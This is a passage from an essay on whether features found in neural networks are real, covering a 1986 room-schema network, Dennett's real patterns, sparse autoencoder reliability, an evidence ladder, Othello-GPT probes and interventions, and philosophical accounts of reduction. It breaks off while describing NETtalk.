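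On this account, the kitchen schema is a lasting tendency of certain units to become active together, and the pattern that follows "oven" is one instance of that tendency at work. Schemata "are not things" in the sense that the network stores no separate description of a kitchen, but the tendency exists even when the network isn't running, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. So the further claim that schemas emerge "at the moment they are needed" is true of the patterns but misleading about the coalitions of units that produce them.

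"Emerge" can also suggest something more mysterious than the researchers meant. *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure* (2023) uses a definition of emergence in which new, coherent patterns arise at the large scale as a complex system organises itself. Turbulence, the example in the 1986 chapter, depends on how the elements of a fluid interact and can't be found in any one of them. The kitchen pattern is emergent in the same way, but anyone with the network's 780 weights and 40 biases can calculate where it will appear.

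The researchers also wrote that schemas can have "varying degrees of existence". If strong weights bind a coalition together, its peak is steep, and turning on one part turns on the rest. If the weights are weaker, the peak is rounder, and the network moves easily between versions of the pattern. A theorist who writes schemas as data structures has to decide which aspects of a kitchen are fixed, which belong to the schema at all, and whether there should be a schema. In the network, each of these depends on how strongly the units are bound together.

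It would be clearer to say that cohesion has degrees, since a loose crowd exists just as much as a tight one. The idea also implies that any two units with a slightly positive weight between them form a very faint schema, and a network of 40 units has hundreds of pairs. We therefore need a criterion for when a coalition is cohesive enough to be worth counting as a part.

### Whether a pattern repays its description

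Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a test that can serve this purpose, although his own subject was whether beliefs are real. He printed a series of frames of 900 dots, each with alternating black and white bars ten dots wide, and added different amounts of random noise to them. Any frame can be transmitted dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise also has a shorter description, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows, until this description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot one. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if the data have some description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found it. He connected this with prediction, since someone who has spotted the bars can guess the next dot correctly more often than chance, though not every time.

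To apply the test to the rooms, suppose someone runs the network 1,000 times with a single descriptor clamped and records the final states. Listing all 40 units for every run takes 40,000 bits. Someone could instead write out the five typical rooms once, which takes 5 × 40 = 200 bits, and then label each run with one of them. If the five are equally common, each label takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, so 1,000 labels take about 2,320. The total is about 2,520 bits, a sixteenth of the full list.

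The total has to include the 200 bits for the typical rooms. Dennett makes a similar point about proper names. A very short description like "Frame F" works only for a receiver who knows what the name stands for. A general system would need a name for every possible frame, and the names would be as long as the frames.

Mixed rooms reduce the saving. If some runs begin with clashing clues, such as "bed" and "sofa", and end in states that match none of the five, we need a sixth label for "none of these". This lengthens each label to about 2.58 bits, and after the sixth label we also have to list all 40 units.

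| Mixed rooms in 1,000 runs | Bits, using the five room types | Bits, listing every unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,520 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 6,780 | 40,000 |
| 500 | 22,780 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 42,780 | 40,000 |

The saving disappears when about 930 of the 1,000 rooms are mixed. But we can describe a room that is almost a bedroom in fewer bits if, instead of listing every unit, we write "bedroom, except for" and name the differences, at about 5.3 bits each. Naming smaller coalitions can shorten the description further. If the easy chair and the floor lamp are nearly always present or absent together, a single name for the pair saves about 5.3 bits whenever it replaces two exceptions. Defining the name takes about 10.6 bits, so there is a net saving from the third use. A name for two units that seldom appear together would never save as many bits as its definition takes, which gives us a reason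 not to count every faint coalition as a schema.

The number of bits saved could measure "degrees of existence", but it depends on which runs we record. An experimenter who always clamped two clashing descriptors might see no typical kitchens, even though the weights were unchanged. Anyone who says that the network has a kitchen schema should therefore state the range of inputs over which that description works.

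What we want the description to preserve also matters. Dennett notes that we sometimes care only that a frame has bars with 25% noise, not which dots are wrong. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's *Brainchildren* adds that randomness becomes very easy to compress when the aim is to reproduce its statistics rather than one exact signal. "A tenth of the rooms are mixed" is a short description, and it is enough if we want to know how often the five types will fail, but not if we want to know what was in those rooms.

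### Gliders, and patterns with more than one source

Dennett's clearest example of a part that no single element contains comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick, and in all other cases it is off. A pattern of five cells that are on, called a glider, reappears every four ticks one square further along a diagonal. No cell ever moves, but someone who recognises a glider can predict, without applying the rule to any cell, that it will be ten squares further on in 40 ticks if nothing gets in its way.

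The typical rooms support the same kind of shortcut. If "oven" is the only clue, we can predict without looking at any weights that "toaster" will come on and "bathtub" will stay off. This prediction also has conditions, since it may fail if someone clamps "bed" as well.

One set of data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and makes fewer errors, but has to work harder for each prediction. Both make money, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. Similarly, one person might describe the room network by its five types and another by its smaller coalitions. The first description is quicker to use, but the second works better for fancy bedrooms. We don't have to choose between them, especially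 since the types are made of the coalitions.

However, a pattern can pass Dennett's test regardless of what produced it. A program that looked up five stored rooms could produce the same 1,000 final states from single clues, and the same saving in bits. Dennett accepts this consequence. He made a second set of frames by scattering dots around five centres, then sharpening the edges by letting the majority colour take over within a small window. The result looked much like the printed bars. He argued that even when we have good evidence about which process was at work, it can be reasonable to describe both results as bars and ignore the difference. He contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's position that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of structures exists in the brain.

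Dennett's position is reasonable if the question is whether talk of beliefs refers to anything, but it is too permissive for someone who wants to know what parts a network has. A stored description and a coalition of units are different parts, even if they produce the same record. The fancy bedroom helps distinguish them because the two would behave differently in that case.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more demanding criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program should be able to make that interpretation. The five typical rooms would pass, because a program could compare the 40 activations with each of the five and report the closest. This criterion applies to the system's states, while Dennett's applies to the data. In the room network the states and the data coincide,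 because there are no hidden units and the output is the network's entire final state.

### What the researchers put in by hand

How much the example proves depends on how much of the result the researchers built into it. A unit for "television" already stands for an ordinary concept, so the network shows how a kitchen could be a pattern over household objects, but not how those objects could be patterns over anything simpler. Rumelhart and colleagues agreed that the example was high-level. They replied that in a more realistic network, a television would be a pattern over many units, and the pattern would vary for different sets. If televisions in bedrooms tend to be smaller, the network would also link the type of television to the rest of the room. This is plausible, but they had not built such a network.

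The "oven" unit isn't the kitchen schema if most of the kitchen pattern can form without it. "Stove", "refrigerator" and "toaster" should also be strongly linked to one another, and the researchers say that such a system can find a reasonably good stable state even when a central part of the schema is missing. A critic might still call "oven" the kitchen unit under another name, because people rarely describe an oven in any other room, but that may only make it an excellent sign of a kitchen.

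The data are a weaker point. In a footnote, the researchers said that they had not designed the survey as a formal experiment and had slightly modified the answers "to emphasize certain points in our example". They didn't list the changes, so we can't tell whether, for example, the dip between "window" and "drapes" was in the original answers. They had also asked about exactly five kinds of room, which makes it less surprising that the network has five peaks, although it did recover the five groups without labels. The network shows what a schema could be, but it provides hardly any evidence about how people represent rooms.

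The network also has only one unit for each descriptor, so it can't represent a living room with two easy chairs. The researchers suggested several sets of units, one for each role a chair might play. Balkenius (1993), in *Neural Mechanisms for Self-Organization of Emergent Schemata*, objected to slots of this kind in a related model of sentences. A long text might need a slot for the actor of the second relative clause of the third sentence. And what the network learned in one slot would not carry over to the others, because the usual learning rules affect only the units active at the time.

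Balkenius also complained that connectionist accounts of schemas had left out events that unfold in time. The 1986 chapter does include one sequence, a game of tic-tac-toe between two nearly identical networks, each settling on a move that changes the board for the other. But the order of play comes from the changing board, and no coalition represents the whole game. A schema for a restaurant visit would have to represent the order of events itself, such as people ordering before they eat.

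Finally, the network learned nothing, since the researchers calculated its weights from the survey. They replied that they could in principle have presented the 80 descriptions one at a time and let a learning rule adjust the weights. Later work makes this reply more convincing. Balkenius described a network in which each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends, and showed that the weights come to depend on how often units are active together. For the oven and the refrigerator in the made-up counts, his approximation gives a weight of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum and 0 means no relation. So a learning rule can find the strong link that the 1986 formula produces. However, in his network the weight from one unit to another can differ from the weight in the opposite direction, so the proof that goodness always rises does not apply.

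Rumelhart and colleagues could recognise a kitchen in the network's final state because they had labelled all 40 units themselves. They expected networks in general to need hidden units to hold their coalitions together, and they warned against mistaking such a unit for a schema. Learned hidden units come without labels, so researchers could not recognise a kitchen from them in the same way.

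## Testing whether a feature belongs to the network and does any work

People who inspect learned hidden units one at a time often can't find a sensible label for them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Someone who took this unit for a cat detector would wrongly predict its response to pictures of cars, and switching it off to study how the network processes cats would also disrupt how it processes cars.

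Researchers therefore look for features in patterns across many units. There are far more possible patterns than units, so a method that searches them for features will always find some. Before asking what a feature does, we have to ask whether it belongs to the network or the method produced it.

### Directions and superposition

Sometimes a unit is polysemantic only because of how we look at the network. Suppose a layer has two units, and an oven produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) while a bed produces (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both objects. But we can measure how far a state extends in the "oven" direction by multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results. The oven scores 1 and the bed scores 0, so the two features don't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that polysemantic units don't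 prove that features overlap.

A layer has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has units, so if it has more features than units, some of the features' directions must overlap. This overlap is called superposition if each feature can still be recovered with reasonable accuracy.

This is possible even with a single unit. Suppose an oven adds 1 to the unit's activation and a bed subtracts 1. One readout detects an oven whenever the activation is positive, and another detects a bed whenever it is negative. Both are correct for kitchens, bedrooms and empty rooms, but fail for a studio flat, where the oven and the bed cancel out and leave the same activation as an empty room. If ovens and beds each appear in 5% of rooms, independently of each other, both appear in only one room in 400. By the formula that Shi and colleagues give for this case, the readouts then account for about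 95% of the variation in each feature, whereas if the unit represented only ovens, the network would miss every bed.

So superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. How well it works also depends on the reader. A linear reader, which can only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results, accounts for at most half of the variation in this example, no matter how rare ovens and beds are. Someone who tried only linear readers might conclude that the unit carried poor information about ovens.

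Researchers can check all of this directly in small networks with known features. But nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers have to estimate the directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most popular tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that people train on the activations of the first. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, x.
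2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list. Each entry, called a latent, is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.
3. A decoder gives each latent a direction in the original space. It multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds them all up, which produces a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

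loss = (distance between x and its reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The number λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Some newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents for each input. In either case, most latents are zero most of the time.

A person or another language model then reads the passages where a latent is most active and writes a description, such as "percentage signs". To score the description, researchers usually test whether a language model can use it to predict where the latent will be active in other text.

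The loss doesn't depend on what the original network does with its activations, and the penalty can favor latents that don't match the network's features. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a latent for each can reconstruct a blue square perfectly, and the latents add up to 2. An autoencoder with a single latent for "blue square" can also reconstruct it perfectly, but by Pythagoras's theorem that latent needs a value of only 1.41. The second autoencoder has a lower loss, even though the network in this example has no separate "blue square" feature.

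### Different seeds and different sizes

If autoencoders find the network's own features, two trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a small language model, Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

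The latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both comparisons. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a pair of larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times the size, 30% were shared.

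An unshared latent could be a real feature that the other run missed, because a language model may have far more features than an autoencoder has latents, and each training run may find a different sample of them. Many of the unshared latents had poor descriptions, but some had good ones, including a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. However, if the runs were sampling from a fixed stock of features, larger autoencoders should cover more of it and overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight.

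Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders found that over 90% of latents were shared. But agreement between seeds isn't enough to show that a feature belongs to the network, because two runs with the same bias towards "blue square" would agree on it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, instead varied the size, training eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They then moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. The reconstruction improved if a latent added something the smaller autoencoder lacked, and got worse if it mostly duplicated what was already there. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in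 the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Leask and colleagues also found that latents in large autoencoders can be combinations of simpler ones, so a larger autoencoder is not necessarily better. They trained another autoencoder to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents from only 2,304 new ones. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

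The first result is stronger than the second. The parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the larger autoencoder's directions, so the list may leave out much of "Einstein". Another sparse autoencoder found those parts, and it has the same tendency to find tidy components. Still, neither result fits the idea that an autoencoder of one correct size would have complete latents that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. That's sensible for an engineer, but it means that "the autoencoder has a latent for Einstein" is not yet a claim about the language model.

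### Random networks and random directions

Another way to separate the method's contribution from the network's is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then judged whether the words highlighted in other passages matched each description.

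The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring method can detect an absence of structure. But a random network still has structure. It turns each word into an arbitrary pattern, and as long as that pattern stays the same, an autoencoder can learn a latent for the word. An accurate description of such a latent describes the text rather than the network.

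Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things. In random networks, latents stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues criticize the average score because it doesn't distinguish a latent for the word "Tuesday" from a more interesting one, but they don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks have learned.

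In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, and all four accounted for about 71% of its variation. Three found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct its data fairly well even when most of the features it lists are wrong.

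They trained autoencoders on real language models, with decoder directions fixed at random from the start. In one test of whether a single latent could identify a concept, such as a person's profession, a fixed autoencoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. The fixed autoencoders did clearly worse in other tests. At one setting, they accounted for 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for fully trained ones.

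Korznikov and colleagues put more emphasis on a third version, whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It nearly matched full training on most tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the third version still had plenty of room to learn. Under that limit, a direction can turn by about 37 degrees and reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fixed version is therefore the better control.

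### Reasoning features and the trouble with steering

The problem is worse for more ambitious claims. Several research groups have reported finding latents for reasoning by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with text in which it doesn't. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that the reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "therefore". They took the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into text without reasoning. These words alone activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

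Sparsity may explain why. Suppose a stretch of reasoning always has strength 1 in the "wait" direction, and everything else about it is spread over 100 other directions at 0.1 each. The two parts are equally large overall, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If each direction has its own latent and λ is 0.4, the best solution reduces every latent by 0.2 and sets it to zero if it would become negative. The "wait" latent is then 0.8, and the other 100 are zero. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version of this, though for an idealised autoencoder that already has the right directions.

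For the latents that passed the word test, they had a language model search for counterexamples. It wrote passages that activated a latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the latent no longer activated. No latent survived both tests. This standard is severe because a determined search will find exceptions to nearly any detector, and finding them doesn't show how common they are. The result does undermine the label "reasoning feature" for the latents that people had proposed. But the models could still represent reasoning internally without a single latent for it, just as no single unit held the kitchen schema.

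Steering tests a latent by its effects. An experimenter turns the latent up or down while the model is running and looks at what the model writes. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its usual maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby shop. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on a different model, Llama 3.1. They succeeded in basic cases, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had trouble telling apart latents with similar themes.

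The original demonstration therefore shows a real effect but supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. If setting a latent to five times its maximum observed value produces output about bridges, but its normal values have no recognisable effect, we've learned only how the model behaves in an unusual state. Trying many strengths and reporting the best one also gives researchers more chances to find an effect that fits the label.

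### A ladder of evidence

These studies used different kinds of evidence, and a feature can pass one test and fail another. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The table lists each level with a typical false positive and a control that can expose it.

| Level | Claim | Typical false positive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Something can predict the feature from the activations better than a stated guess made without them | The score is no better than for a network that has learned nothing | The best simple guess, and an untrained network |
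| 2. Accessibility | A reader of a stated kind recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | The reader works out the answer for itself | The same reader, trained on arbitrary labels |
| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | The latent has a good label, but another run doesn't find it | New seeds and sizes, and data with known features |
| 4. Substitution | Behaviour stays the same if a reconstruction replaces the activations | A good average hides failures on rare inputs | Inputs on which the missing features matter |
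| 5. Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Any large push would have disturbed the output | Equally large pushes in random directions |
| 6. Faithful mechanism | The account predicts the results of experiments that nobody used to build it | The account fits only the cases that suggested it | Predictions made in advance |

The order of the levels is useful, but a feature can pass a high level without passing the ones below it. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of a model's latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to see whether the model would place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72–0.74 at most settings, while autoencoders with fixed random directions still scored 0.57–0.62. Interventions can therefore partly succeed at level 5 using directions that fail at level 3.

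Philosophers have also asked when an internal state represents something. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) splits the first two criteria more finely. The signals that leave the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before that information is in a usable format. A rat in a maze may have easily readable information about the texture of the walls and not use it. Level 1 of the ladder concerns information, level 2 format, and use doesn't come in until level 5.

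Misrepresentation is not a separate level. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, because a consistent flip loses no information. We can say that they misrepresent the position only because we know how the person uses them, in this case to guide a hand. So an experimenter who knows only what information a state carries can't show that it is ever wrong.

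### Climbing the ladder with Othello

The best-known test case for the ladder is a network that plays the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. As Leask and colleagues summarise the finding, networks trained in this way "explicitly represent the board state".

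The first evidence came from probes, small networks that people train to predict something from another network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probes became popular in the study of language, where researchers used them to look for things like parts of speech. They also urge caution about what one can conclude from the presence of information. This caution is especially important in Othello because the list of moves completely determines the board. Any network that preserves the list also preserves the information about the board, even if it has learned nothing about Othello.

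A probe can also score well by guessing the most common answer. If a square is empty in 70% of positions, a probe that always answers "empty" will be right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kinds of probes on an untrained copy of the network. Those probes were wrong about roughly a quarter of the squares, while the best probes on the trained network were wrong about fewer than 2%. The probes were equally powerful in both cases, so training the network must have changed what they could get from its activations.

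These probes had a hidden layer, so they may have done some of the computation themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had shown how serious this problem could be. They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it, and probes with a hidden layer learned most of the labels. When Li and colleagues tried linear probes on Othello-GPT, the error rose to about a fifth of the squares. It looked as if either the network stored the board in a complicated format or the hidden-layer probes were calculating it.

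*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a simpler explanation. The earlier probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white. But Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and its activations distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified nearly every square correctly.

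The labels mattered because a disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. To work out the colour, a linear probe would have to check whether the disc's owner and the player to move match in this way, which is the kind of task that the BOTH and ANY networks needed a hidden unit for. The linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours". A failed probe may show only that one type of probe did not find one particular property.

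This success also helps at level 3, but it doesn't settle identification. The researchers chose the 64 squares and the three labels in advance, so the probes could not have revealed that the network divides the board in some other way, such as into lines of discs. An unsupervised method that repeatedly found the same directions without labels could provide independent support. Heap and colleagues mention a related result for chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Random networks are a more informative control for chess than for language, because useful ideas in chess don't correspond to particular words in the input.

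A substitution test would delete a layer's activations, put back only what the 64 squares account for, and check whether the network still predicts legal moves. Editing single squares doesn't test this, because it leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Results from language models suggest that even a good score would need further checking. The smallest autoencoder that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 prevented 91.5% of the damage that replacing the layer with zeros did to the model's predictions. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat, and the figure fell to 87.6% when the baseline was the layer's average activations. The same autoencoder had no latent for "make sure", and when that phrase appeared, its reconstruction error rose twice as much as the next-largest autoencoder's.

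Othello-GPT is better known for the evidence at level 5. Li and colleagues altered the network's activations in the middle of a game until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's next predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the network averaged between two and three mistakes per position, because its predictions still fit the old board. The edit reduced this to about one mistake for every ten positions. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results just by moving the activations along their "mine" and "yours" directions.

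This result is hard to explain as just the effect of a large disturbance, because random damage might make the predictions worse but would not make them right for a particular different board. Some of the altered boards could not have come from any legal sequence of moves, so the network can't have memorized the answers in training. The edits also meet the criterion of misrepresentation, at least under artificial conditions. The actual game has a white disc on some square, the internal state has a black one, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if the internal state were correct. A good further test would be to look at the unedited network's mistakes. If it predicts an illegal move, and a probe shows a wrong board on which that move would be legal, then the network misrepresents boards even without edits.

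By the definition used so far, the board state in Othello-GPT is functionally real. Whether the network has a model of Othello is a harder question, which belongs to level 6. "World model" can mean that the network tracks the board, or that it does so using something like the rules of the game. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 research post, supported the first claim and cast doubt on the second. The researchers found many separate rules that each apply to a small region of the board, such as one that updates a certain square when a certain pattern of discs and moves appears beside it. They could not rule out that the network also has a general procedure, but they thought the collection of local rules was more likely.

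Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether the network had learned the rules by examining its predicted moves rather than its internals. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network with the right model should allow the same continuations after both. A version of the network trained on randomly generated games did well on tests of this kind. One trained on real tournament games did badly, although nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Any claim about "Othello-GPT" must therefore specify which games the network was trained on.

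Local rules and an internal board are compatible. A network could use hundreds of local rules to work out which discs are where, and then choose its moves from the result. The board would be real at one level of description, and the rules would explain, at the level below, how the network maintains it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only produces the same outputs as a network from one whose steps also match those inside it. An explanation in which Othello-GPT flips discs by a general rule might produce the same outputs as the network in ordinary games without matching its internal steps.

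The two accounts make different predictions about unusual positions. If the network has a general procedure for flipping discs, it should handle a long diagonal line that almost never occurred in training about as well as a common one. If it has only local rules, it should make mistakes where no rule covers the pattern, and a researcher who has listed the rules should be able to predict which squares it will get wrong.

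## Reducing one level to another in both directions

If Othello-GPT's internal board consists of activations, then the description of the network in terms of boards must fit the description in terms of activations in both directions. Going up from the lower level, the activations must determine the board, so the network can't have the same activations on two occasions but different boards. Going down, each board, and each change to a board, must have a counterpart in the activations, and producing that counterpart must have the effects that the description in terms of boards predicts.

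A car's fuel gauge meets the first condition but not the second. The driver can read the fuel level from the needle, but pushing the needle to "full" doesn't make the car go any further. Someone who only reads a network's internal states, without changing them, can't tell whether a state affects the network's behavior or, like the needle, only tracks something that does.

### Bridge laws and multiple realisability

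The classic account of how two levels connect comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose book *The Structure of Science* (1961) treats reduction as a kind of proof. One theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. The two theories usually use different terms, so the proof also needs premises that link those terms, which philosophers call bridge laws.

Gases are the standard example. Mechanics implies that, for a simple gas,

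pressure × volume = ⅔ × number of molecules × their average kinetic energy

Nothing here mentions temperature. But suppose we add the bridge law that the average kinetic energy is 3/2 × k × temperature, where k is a constant. The two fractions cancel, which leaves the familiar gas law:

pressure × volume = number of molecules × k × temperature

This bridge works in both directions, because the average energy of the molecules fixes the temperature and the temperature fixes their average energy.

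Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics and psychology can't expect bridges like this. People can pay with coins, a cheque or a string of shells. A law of economics may hold for all of them, but the matching physical description would be an open-ended list of things with nothing physical in common. Philosophers call payment multiply realisable. A psychological state is also multiply realisable if a person, an octopus and a computer could all be in it.

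In *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure describes how symbolic cognitive scientists concluded that they could study the mind without studying the brain, because a program can run on many kinds of hardware. That conclusion doesn't follow, because multiple realisability means only that no single low-level counterpart covers every system. Each system still needs its own.

Researchers often study a neural network's hidden units with cluster analysis, which groups inputs that produce similar patterns of activity. The philosopher John Sutton, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Cognitive Science* (edited by Slezak, Caelli and Clark, 1995), notes that networks trained from different random starting weights may have the same clusters even if their individual weights are entirely different. In that case the clusters are multiply realised, though each network's weights and inputs still determine its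 clusters.

Sutton concludes that reduction requires less than Nagel's kind of bridge. In the strictest case, the two properties are one property with two names. In a looser case, which philosophers call supervenience, the lower-level property fixes the higher-level one, but other lower-level properties could have fixed it too. For example, reducing haircuts to physical arrangements requires good reason to think that each haircut is some such arrangement, but not a list of every arrangement that counts as a haircut.

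Sutton was arguing against Andy Clark, who held that a level of explanation is legitimate if it is interesting and useful. Clark relied on cases like a sealed glass vessel that breaks because the gas inside it has become hotter. The impact of particular molecules breaks the glass, but the rise in temperature explains why some molecules or other were bound to break it. Sutton replied that usefulness can't be enough, because theories of phlogiston and animal spirits were useful to the people who held them. He required that the things an explanation refers to be causally active as well as reducible.

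Sutton seems right about usefulness, but supervenience is only the upward condition, and even an idle part of a network supervenes on its units. Whether a part counts as real therefore depends mostly on whether it is causally active, and checking that takes an experiment.

### Reductions that change the subject

Reductions also differ in whether the lower level is still about the same things. Smolensky took two terms for this difference from the philosopher John Haugeland. A systematic reduction explains a process by breaking it into smaller processes about the same subject. A program that plays a board game might have one part that generates possible moves and another that evaluates them, and both parts are about the game. Intentional instantiation comes at the bottom of this hierarchy, where processes with the same form but a different subject carry out the simplest steps exactly. The part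 that generates moves might run on procedures for handling lists, which have nothing to do with games.

According to Smolensky, symbolic theories of the mind do nearly all their explaining by systematic reduction, and their supporters may not count the final step, where the subject changes, as psychology. In his own approach that change is essential, because an accurate explanation of intuition has to go down to units that don't stand for everyday concepts. He compared this with the reduction of thermodynamics to mechanics, where the subject changes from heat and temperature to masses and velocities, and no single molecule has a temperature.

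By this standard, the network of rooms, whose units already stand for household objects, is closer to a systematic reduction.

Smolensky wanted an approximate relation between levels, like that between quantum and Newtonian mechanics, and he called it refinement. Physicists often derive the higher-level laws by taking limits in which, roughly, masses become very large and speeds very small. Smolensky listed similar limits for networks, such as unlimited time to settle, a very large number of units and no overlap between stored patterns. He thought that when a network comes close to these limits, an approximate higher-level explanation is legitimate and usually the only one available.

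This kind of derivation still needs bridge laws. An equation for activations can't imply anything about verbs or kitchens until someone specifies which patterns of activation correspond to them. The more the two levels differ in subject matter, the more the derivation depends on this step. When researchers specify these correspondences, they can also read into a network what they later claim to find there.

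### What NETtalk's designers supplied

Verschure argued that this had happened with NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986 to read English aloud. Its input was a window of seven characters, each coded by a group of 29 units. Its output units stood for features of pronunciation, such as "nasal" or "voiced". The network learned to produce the right features for the middle character. Verschure reports that it reached 95% accuracy after training on 50,000 words and 78% on new ones.

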